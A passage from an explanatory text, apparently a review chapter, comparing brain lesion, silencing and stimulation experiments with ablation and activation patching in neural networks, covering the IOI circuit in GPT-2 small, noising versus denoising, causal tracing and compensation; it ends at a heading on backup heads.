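| Electrical stimulation | Extra spikes on top of whatever the neurons were doing | While the current flows |

Surgeons make the oldest kind of lesion by opening the skull and sucking out tissue they can see. Ibotenic acid makes lesions by overstimulating neurons until they die. Muscimol suppresses neurons by imitating GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. It takes 10 to 20 minutes to work fully, and Bell and Bultitude warn that traces of its effect can remain up to a day later. To cool the cortex, experimenters lay a small loop against its surface and pump cold fluid through the loop. This method suits large areas but not deep ones.

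Chemogenetics resembles optogenetics, but the added gene makes a receptor that responds to a chosen drug instead of light. In both methods, a virus usually carries the gene into the neurons. The optogenetic protein channelrhodopsin lets positive ions into the cell under blue light, which makes the cell fire. Halorhodopsin, which moves chloride ions in, and archaerhodopsin, which moves hydrogen ions out, both make the cell less likely to fire. Experimenters can also silence an area indirectly by exciting its inhibitory neurons, as Zatka-Haas and colleagues did. Often only a fraction of the intended neurons take up the gene, so a weak effect may be due to weak silencing.

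A gene knock-out affects neural activity indirectly, by removing a protein. The neurons remain and still fire, but the animal has usually developed without the protein from conception, and other genes may have partly compensated for its absence. Duration matters for the other methods too, because a brain has weeks to reorganise after a lesion but almost no time to do so during an optogenetic flash of light.

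Researchers have also drawn wrong conclusions from damage to passing fibres. After surgeons sucked out monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, the animals became bad at *reversal learning*, which means switching when the rewarded object changes. Bell and Bultitude describe how Rudebeck and colleagues repeated the lesion with a toxin that spares fibres and found no deficit in reversal learning. Removing a small strip, placed to cut the fibres, reproduced the deficit. Both the surgical and the toxin lesions left monkeys unable to lower the value they placed on a food they had just eaten their fill of. So the area itself contributes to updating the value of a food, while the reversal deficit came from disconnecting other parts of the brain.

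### Ablation in artificial networks

A researcher who ablates a unit in an artificial network can choose exactly what to put in its place: 0 (*zero ablation*), the unit's average over many inputs (*mean ablation*), or its value on another input drawn at random (*resample ablation*). If the researcher picks that other input deliberately, the method becomes activation patching. *Optimal ablation*, the method that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes, uses whichever constant harms the model least. Let L(a) be the model's average error when the component always has the value a, and L the error of the intact model. The component's importance is then

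Δ = minₐ L(a) − L

The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose a unit is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the rest, and the network subtracts 5 from it to get the correct outputs, −1 and +1. Zero ablation makes the output −5 every time, for an average squared error of 26. Mean ablation makes it 0, for an error of 1, and optimal ablation does the same because the mean, 5, is the best constant here. Resampling gives the correct output half the time and the opposite one otherwise, for an error of 2. Most of the error under zero ablation comes from feeding the later stage a value it never normally receives, and very little comes from the lost information.

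Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the smallest error, so its error cannot be larger than that of zero or mean ablation, which also use constants. Its error also cannot be larger than that of resampling from independent inputs, which is an average of the errors from many constants. Its advantage is that the error attributed to the component includes as little incidental damage as replacement with a constant can cause.

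All four replacements last for a single run. The weights don't change and the next run is normal, so the network can't relearn the task as an injured animal might, although later layers do respond to the replacement within the run. Silencing an artificial unit can also improve performance. In another experiment that Neuro4ML describes, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play Space Invaders and found two nodes whose removal raised its score. Silencing nodes in combination ranked their importance differently from silencing them one at a time.

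The brain instruments that silence neurons resemble zero ablation. None of those in the table above is a counterpart to mean or resample ablation.

### Stimulating area MT

The best-known gain-of-function result in perception research comes from MT, the motion area whose inactivation impaired Katz and colleagues' monkeys. Earlier lesion experiments had also suggested that MT contributes to motion perception. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that a small injection of ibotenic acid into MT raised a monkey's threshold for judging motion by a factor of 3 to 8 the next day. The deficit affected only the side of the visual field opposite the lesion. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes, and it recovered within a week. A complete lesion of MT on one side left another monkey with a smaller but permanent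 deficit.

Newsome and colleagues saw that these results did not settle what MT contributes. MT might only have played a permissive role, supplying steady, unspecific drive to another area that held the signals about direction. Recordings made this less likely, since single MT neurons carried enough information for the task. One neuron could distinguish the two directions when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1%. But as with choice probability, the recordings do not show that the monkey used this information.

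In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested directly whether monkeys use MT neurons to judge motion. More than 90% of these neurons prefer some direction of motion, and those with similar preferences lie together in columns, so a weak current at one point mostly excites neurons with similar preferences. They first recorded from the cluster at the tip of the electrode, then matched the position, speed and direction of a display of moving dots to its preferences. On each trial, some of the dots moved together, either in the cluster's preferred direction or in the opposite one, and the rest moved at random. The monkey watched the dots for one or two seconds, then looked at one of two lights to report their direction. On half the trials, the experimenters stimulated the cluster with pulses of 10 microamperes, 200 a second, for as long as the dots were shown. The monkey earned a drink for reporting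 the dots' direction correctly, so it gained nothing by following the current.

Stimulation shifted the monkeys' answers towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred, as the experimenters had predicted from each cluster's recordings. If the current had only disturbed MT, it should have made the monkeys less accurate for both directions, and extra activity should not have favoured either answer if MT were only permissive. *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) reported a fuller study that again used motion near the limit of what the monkeys could detect, where a small added signal is most likely to change a decision. Ditterich and colleagues found in 2003 that stimulation also sped up choices in the preferred direction.

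The MT stimulation result is about as clean as gain-of-function evidence gets, and it strongly suggests that MT is instructive. It is weaker evidence about how the brain uses MT activity in ordinary vision, because the current drives many neurons in a rhythm that no moving object would produce. The bias in the monkeys' answers also doesn't prove that they saw the dots differently.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

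Nobody can check a lesion study's conclusions about a brain against a known right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Others had photographed the chip and traced its wiring, and a simulation could reproduce the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

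Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. Some of those 385 seemed necessary for only one game, so a naive reader might call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" and another a "Space Invaders transistor", which together would form a textbook double dissociation.

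Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits with simple, general jobs, such as adding two binary digits, and a transistor appears specific to a game because that game needs its circuit to start. A fourth game might well give a different list. The list also doesn't show how the processor works, which an engineering student would roughly describe as fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, and routing numbers between registers and an arithmetic unit. They also recorded the transistors' activity and analysed the tuning of single transistors, the correlations between them and the activity of whole regions. These analyses found plenty of structure that resembled brain data but did not reveal this organisation either. Clustering the transistors by their connections suggested several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.

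Jonas and Kording concede much of the objection that a chip is a poor model of a brain. Brains are noisy, redundant and robust, whereas 44% of the chip's transistors were each needed for every game to run. They also think that a mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the processor, which they consider closer in this respect to a small worm than to a mouse. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic and every part is open to experiment.

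That answer works for access to data but less well for specialisation. The difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lies mainly in the program held in memory, so no search through the processor could have located it. MT, by contrast, contains clusters of neurons each devoted to one direction of motion at one place in the visual field, and interventions there gave sensible results. The size of the part also matters. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems share damage to the video card. She has found the right part but does not know how it draws a picture.

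As a counterexample, the chip refutes the general inference from "removing this part abolishes that behaviour" to "this part is for that behaviour", but it doesn't show that lesions are uninformative in brains. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have meant more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, so that the behaviour isolated a single function. Few tasks isolate a single function of a brain.

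### The dispute over the words

Neuroscientists once hoped that removing and stimulating a neuron would tell them more about its function. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), Kupfermann and Weiss proposed calling a neuron a *command neuron* if it is both necessary and sufficient for starting a behaviour. They also warned that the label might hinder the search for the behaviour's more complex causes.

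Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *“Necessary and sufficient” in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists misuse a phrase from formal logic. In logic, "P is necessary and sufficient for Q" means that each guarantees the other, as with being a square and having four equal sides and four equal angles. Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) illustrates their complaint with *eyeless*, a gene that fruit flies need to grow a retina. Biologists often call it necessary and sufficient, but having it doesn't guarantee a retina, because other genes must act too. The Yoshiharas also think the strict standard has done harm. The Mauthner cell, which triggers a fast escape in fish, failed it and so did not count as a command neuron. They prefer the phrase "indispensable and inducing".

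Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for two experimental results, not as a definition. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient means that it would work in a test tube of water. They seem to be right about the wording, and new terms would not stop anyone from mistaking an experimental result for a causal role. The old terms remain in use. *Connectomes* (2026), for example, describes how researchers silence neurons in a simulation of the whole fly brain to test necessity, activate them to test sufficiency, and then check the predictions in living flies.

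Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that when experimenters call a circuit sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, they have shown only that activating it was enough *for them* to set off a chase, in an animal whose other circuits, muscles and surroundings were already in place. He would call such conditions relative and contingent. They also usually hold on average across many trials and animals, and may fail in any particular one. Changing the wording would not meet his objection. He concludes that intervening is not explaining, and that neuroscientists need a theory of the behaviour as well as a list of the circuits that switch it on or off.

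Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that behaviours have many conditions that are sufficient only together, and that experimenters almost never know them all. For example, neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, may determine whether activating one area affects the next. Two laboratories that set up a social encounter between mice slightly differently could therefore disagree about whether the same neurons are sufficient for a behaviour, even if both did the experiment properly. Krakauer and colleagues (2017) add in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and that one circuit can produce several.

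These objections are reasons not to treat "necessary" and "sufficient" as permanent properties of a component, but the experiments can still show whether a component causes a process or only varies with it. Anderson and Sternberg recall that researchers studying the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins that merely oscillated along with it before Konopka and Benzer found the *per* gene, which is central to the clock.

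The two words can also give way to a plainer report: how much the behaviour changed, when the experimenter moved the component from which value to which other, and in what state of the rest of the network. For the small network this is

effect of A at x = (Y when A is set to 1) − (Y when A is set to 0)

which is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. "Sufficient but not necessary" compresses those two numbers into a phrase and drops the value of x, which is what determines whether A has an effect at all.

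## How activation patching measures a component's effect

The effect of an attention head in a language model, like that of A in the small network, depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Activation patching measures a component's effect by moving it between two values that the model itself produced on two different prompts. The usual procedure takes three runs:

1. *Clean run.* Run the model on a prompt that it completes correctly, and save every component's activation.
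2. *Corrupted run.* Run it on a similar prompt that calls for a different answer or lacks the information needed for the first one, and record the output.
3. *Patched run.* Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered activation.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. If the patched run produces "Paris" and the corrupted run did not, the patched component probably matters for the answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other component. This is slow in large models, so many researchers use attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each patch's effect from gradients.

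The second prompt determines what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that "The Colosseum is in" contains several pieces of information: the text is English, it states a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component might interfere with any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation only the language.

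### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Much of what researchers know about patching comes from one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John handed a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI). The usual measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

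To corrupt the prompt, a researcher can replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, is then usually negative. Zhang and Nanda rescale the result of a patch as

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. If the clean and corrupted runs give 3.5 and −3.5, and patching one head gives −1.4, that head's effect is 2.1 / 7, or 0.3.

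Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that do most of the work. They call this set a *circuit*.

| Type of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attends to "went" and signals a repeat |
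| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Helps to supply the name when the name movers are missing |

"Interpretability in the Wild" studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It started from the logits and worked backwards with path patching, which changes what a component sends to chosen later components only. It also tested the name movers, the heads that copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. Given a name to attend to, a name mover put that name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Since the circuit works by avoiding a repeated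 name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse the model. With an extra sentence that mentioned the correct name again, the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated the other name had no such effect.

When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose gaps in the circuit. Removing some of these sets from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, so their account is incomplete.

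### Noising and denoising

The patched run described above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is called *denoising*. A researcher can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is called *noising*. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits that the two tests can give opposite results.

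Suppose components P and Q are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one. In an AND circuit, the output is on only if both are on, while in an OR circuit it is on if at least one is.

| Circuit | Noising P alone | Denoising P alone |
|---|---|---|
| P AND Q | Output switches off | Output stays off |
| P OR Q | Output stays on | Output switches on |

Denoising alone would miss both components of the AND circuit, and noising alone would miss both components of the OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda think that real transformers contain both patterns: AND where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR where heads perform the same function. The small network is equivalent to an OR circuit, because substituting the equation for C into the one for Y gives Y = max(x, A), which is 1 if either x or A is 1.

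Denoising can also overstate the role of a late component. In another of their invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes the head's effect. Denoising the head alone fails, because the neuron still receives a corrupted word in place of "Peace". So if a denoising patch succeeds, the information passed through that component, but an earlier one may have computed it.

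### Choosing a corruption and a metric

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting the second "John" in IOI prompts by replacing it with the other name and by adding random Gaussian noise to its embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected different heads with each corruption and missed most of the name movers with both. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three name movers with almost every version of the method. Their explanation is that replacing the second "John" mainly changes which of the two names is the answer, while corrupting the earlier names changes the names that the name movers copy.

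Zhang and Nanda prefer replacing a name in the prompt to adding noise. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. With noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other, so the noise seems to have disrupted how these heads work as well as removing information. Giving the S-inhibition heads their clean values fully restored the logit difference after a name replacement (1.04 on the rescaled measure) but restored only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise may have put the model in an off-distribution state, one it never reaches on real text.

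The choice of metric can also hide a head's effect. After the name replacement, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03 on average, so even a head that strongly suppresses "Mary" could lower it by no more than 0.03. Using probability, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the two negative name movers. When they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was about 0.0005 and they detected neither. They detected both using logit difference, which has no lower bound.

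Heimersheim and Nanda also favour logit difference, because components add to logits and not to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the corresponding probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A head that raises the logits of all names equally also leaves the logit difference unchanged. But a patch that merely damages the model may seem to help, because the model often gives the wrong name a high logit in a corrupted run and the damage may lower it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

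### What noising and denoising estimate

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived exactly how the two directions of patching differ. For any component there are four possible runs, because the prompt can be clean or corrupted and the component can take its value from either prompt. Let the first subscript of Y stand for the prompt and the second for the component's value, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. So Y₁₀ is the output on the clean prompt when the component has its corrupted value. Three quantities follow:

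NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

INT = NIE − PIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Noising measures the *natural indirect effect* (NIE), which is how much the output falls when the component alone loses its clean value. Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect* (PIE), which is how much the output rises when the component alone gains its clean value. The *interaction* (INT) is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, so noising measures PIE + INT.

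In the small network, take x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the corrupted one, and patch A:

| | A has its clean value, 1 | A has its corrupted value, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input, x = 1 | Y₁₁ = 1 | Y₁₀ = 1 |
| Corrupted input, x = 0 | Y₀₁ = 1 | Y₀₀ = 0 |

The NIE of A is 0, its PIE is 1 and its INT is −1. A researcher who used only noising would therefore miss A. For a component of an AND circuit, the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0 and the INT is +1.

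These names vary between papers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for what Pearl called the "natural indirect effect". They depart from the convention in epidemiology because noising is now the more common experiment.

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because of the residual stream. A patch changes what one component adds to the stream, while everything else in the stream still comes from the other prompt. Let m be the component's contribution and r the rest of the stream at that point, and let the later layers compute the output as Y = Ψ(r + m). If δₘ and δᵣ are the changes in m and r between the two prompts, then

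INT = δₘᵀ H̄ δᵣ

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the states between the four runs. So the interaction depends on how far the prompts move the component, how far they move the rest of the stream, and how sharply the later computation curves. With single numbers, suppose that m and r both go from 0 to 1 and Y = (r + m)². The four outputs are then 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the NIE is 3, the PIE is 1 and the INT is 2. If Y were 3(r + m) instead, both effects would be 3 and the INT would be 0.

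### How far the two estimates disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average NIE and again by its average PIE, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
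| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one pronoun switched | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings mostly agree when the two prompts are very similar, as expected from the formula for INT. The low values somewhat exaggerate the practical problem because they depend partly on the order of many heads that have almost no effect. But the estimates also disagree about some of the most important heads in the IOI circuit. In the table below, 9.9 stands for head 9 in layer 9 (counting from 0), and the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names.

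| Head | Type | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

Name mover 9.6 ranks 142nd out of 144 heads when measured by noising, which makes it appear to harm the model's performance, but it ranks second when measured by denoising. Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name, such as induction head 5.5, because their effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Putting the clean output of head 5.5 into a prompt about three other people can redirect the name movers, but that prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy.

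Using very similar prompts would make the two rankings agree, but they would still be incomplete. With the names swapped, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, although it ranks head 5.5 second when the corrupted prompt contains unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A large interaction is a sign that a head's measured importance depends on the prompts. Even within one kind of prompt, the PIE varies widely. Its standard deviation across prompts was larger than its average for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

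The INT of a single head does not identify which other components it interacts with. Three of the backup heads with negative INT had nearly the same effect whether or not the researchers had ablated the name movers, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that a head duplicates the name movers. To find which components interact, researchers have to patch several of them together.

### Patching several components at once

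Most studies rank components one at a time and then ablate or keep a whole set of them. That assumes that the single effects predict the joint one. In the small network they don't. Noising A alone leaves Y at 1, and so does noising C, which is 0 on both inputs. Noising both lowers Y to 0. For any two components P and Q that a researcher noises together,

joint effect = NIE of P + NIE of Q + cross-interaction

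and the cross-interaction between A and C is 1. With more components there is a cross-interaction for every group of two or more, so the number of terms grows exponentially.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effects of two consecutive MLP layers combine when GPT-2 small has to choose a later year to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

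Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, by replacing their outputs with their values on prompts about unrelated people, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. On 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts, ablating all the heads lowered it less than ablating the circuit did. The other 118 heads account for the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated too, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. With every head ablated, nothing can carry the names to the last word, so the model should have no preference between them.

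If each head contributed a fixed share of the behaviour, ablating part of a system could not reduce the behaviour more than removing the whole system does. Such a result also complicates the standard test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. That test is a noising experiment on many heads at once, so its score includes all the interactions among them.

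Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs by a tool called Tracr, because they already know the correct circuit in these models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 of these models. In 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs, and in the other 30 it was still zero in nearly half the cases where a patch changed the output. Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add up. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do very well on these benchmarks and still misrank the heads of a model trained on text.

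### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

One of the best-known early uses of patching was to look for where a language model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called their version *causal tracing*. They gave prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and restored one internal state at a time. In the terms above, this is denoising, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

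Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

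To test this idea, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value v for a key k. ROME finds a key that represents the subject and a value that makes the model give a new answer, then changes W so that Wk = v while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. The edits worked well, and many readers took this to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

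If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

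Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information about a subject accumulates over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, which is not necessarily where changing the weights can alter the answer. Their result doesn't refute the tracing, but it means a successful edit is weak evidence that tracing found the right place.

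Zhang and Nanda questioned the tracing itself. When they replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle layers was no longer prominent. Across their settings, noise gave a peak two to five times as high. Meng and colleagues had also restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Interactions between layers would produce such a difference.

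Researchers still use causal tracing, but later work has made it a less trusted guide to editing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in the other, Dream. Even the high figure is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, while they asked whether tracing could predict which facts could be edited well at a given layer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still used tracing to help choose which layers of Gemma-2-2B to edit, but it also compared eight candidate ranges of layers directly by making the same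 1,000 edits in each.

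## When other components make up for a missing one

In the small network, silencing A while x is 1 releases C, which keeps Y at 1. A secondary change that preserves the behaviour in this way makes an important component look unimportant. This kind of change is called *compensation*, though language model researchers usually call it *self-repair*.

### Two routes to an eye movement

Monkeys have two main routes for starting a saccade, one through the frontal eye field in the frontal cortex and the other through the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Both areas connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and Bell and Bultitude note that electrically stimulating either one quickly triggers a saccade. In *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, Schiller, True and Conway (1979) reported that monkeys had only subtle deficits after losing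 either route, but lost control of their saccades after losing both.

*The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes a test in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Removing both frontal eye fields, or both superior colliculi, had a fairly small effect on where the monkeys looked. When all four were removed, the monkeys could no longer aim their eyes at the apple, although they still picked it out and ate it.

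Removing both the frontal eye fields and the colliculi shows that the monkey needs at least one of these two routes for eye movements, whereas removing only the frontal eye fields might suggest that they have little to do with eye movements. Even the double removal doesn't show what each route contributes in an intact animal. In the small network, for example, Y survives the loss of A or C but not of both, although C normally contributes nothing. The subtle deficits are evidence that neither structure is only a silent backup like C, because removing such a backup alone should have caused no deficit.

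Monkeys largely recover from losing one structure, but recovery takes time. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which researchers silenced the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the two routes worked independently, the stimulation should still have triggered saccades. It did so only about half the time, and those saccades varied abnormally in where they landed. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one structure can compensate for the other only after the brain has reorganised. A permanent lesion can therefore make two structures look more independent than they are in a healthy brain. Sudden silencing is also an imperfect test, because it may have upset the brainstem circuits that both routes use.

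The opposite hemisphere can also compensate, and surgeons use this to test whether a function depends on two areas working together. They remove one area from the left hemisphere and the other from the right. The animal usually copes well, because the two surviving areas can still communicate across the brain. The surgeons then cut the connections between the hemispheres. If a deficit appears, the function needs the two areas to communicate. Removing either area alone could not have shown this.

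### Compensation without time to reorganise

Some circuits can compensate without reorganising. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, recorded from the premotor cortex of mice waiting to make a movement, when the neurons' activity depends on which movement is coming. They used light to silence much of the area on one side of the brain. After the light went off, the activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. It did not return after they silenced both sides, so the intact hemisphere must have supplied the missing information.

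The mice do need this area, since silencing one side of it during the wait biases their choices towards the silenced side, according to *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*. The result of an experiment may therefore depend on when the silencing ends. A mouse that has to move before the activity recovers may choose wrongly, while one that moves later may show no effect. Compensation in the parietal area LIP was slower, with the monkeys' bias shrinking over a few hundred trials. However, recovery does not always mean that another component took over, because an area that was only permissive can also prove dispensable after a while.

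Compensation can look complete when it is only partial. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a 2016 experiment in which Trouche and colleagues tagged cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, that were active while mice were in a place associated with cocaine. The tagged cells made up about 6% of the region's main neurons. When the researchers silenced them with light, other CA1 cells that had been quiet became active and formed an alternative map of the same place, and the mice lost their preference for the place. The new map did not carry the association with cocaine, so an experimenter who checked only whether the hippocampus still had a map would have overestimated the compensation.

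Silencing a larger part of an area can do less harm than silencing a smaller part. Animals can often retrieve memories without the dentate gyrus, but silencing only the 6 to 9% of its cells that were active during learning impairs both forming and retrieving memories. Silencing a similar number of random cells impairs neither. Other areas may take over when the whole dentate gyrus is silent, but continue to rely on it when it is mostly working and sends them an incomplete signal. This explanation is speculative. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* suggests only, more generally, that short and long interventions may trigger different compensatory mechanisms.

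### Knocking a gene out and knocking it down

Geneticists have found a case in which compensation depends on how they disrupt a gene. A knock-out removes a protein by altering the DNA, while a *knock-down* leaves the DNA alone and interferes with the RNA that carries the gene's instructions, so that cells make much less of the protein. In 2015, Rossi and colleagues reported that knocking down *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels, caused severe blood vessel defects in zebrafish. Knocking it out caused no obvious defects, even though a knock-out removes the protein more thoroughly.

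Rossi and colleagues tested whether the knock-down molecule was toxic by injecting it into the knock-out fish. It harmed them less than it harmed normal fish, whereas a toxic molecule should have harmed both equally. They then found that the knock-out fish had raised the expression of several other genes, but the knock-down fish had not. Supplying some of those genes' products to knock-down fish reduced the defects, so the extra expression probably explains why the knock-out fish were healthy.

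El-Brolosy and colleagues identified a trigger for this compensation in 2019, using zebrafish and mouse cells. A mutated gene often still produces RNA, which the cell recognises as faulty and destroys. This destruction raised the expression of genes with similar sequences. Mutants that produced no RNA from the gene did not compensate and had worse defects, so the trigger was the faulty RNA rather than the missing protein. A researcher who tried only one kind of mutation could easily have misjudged how much the animal depends on the gene.

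### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

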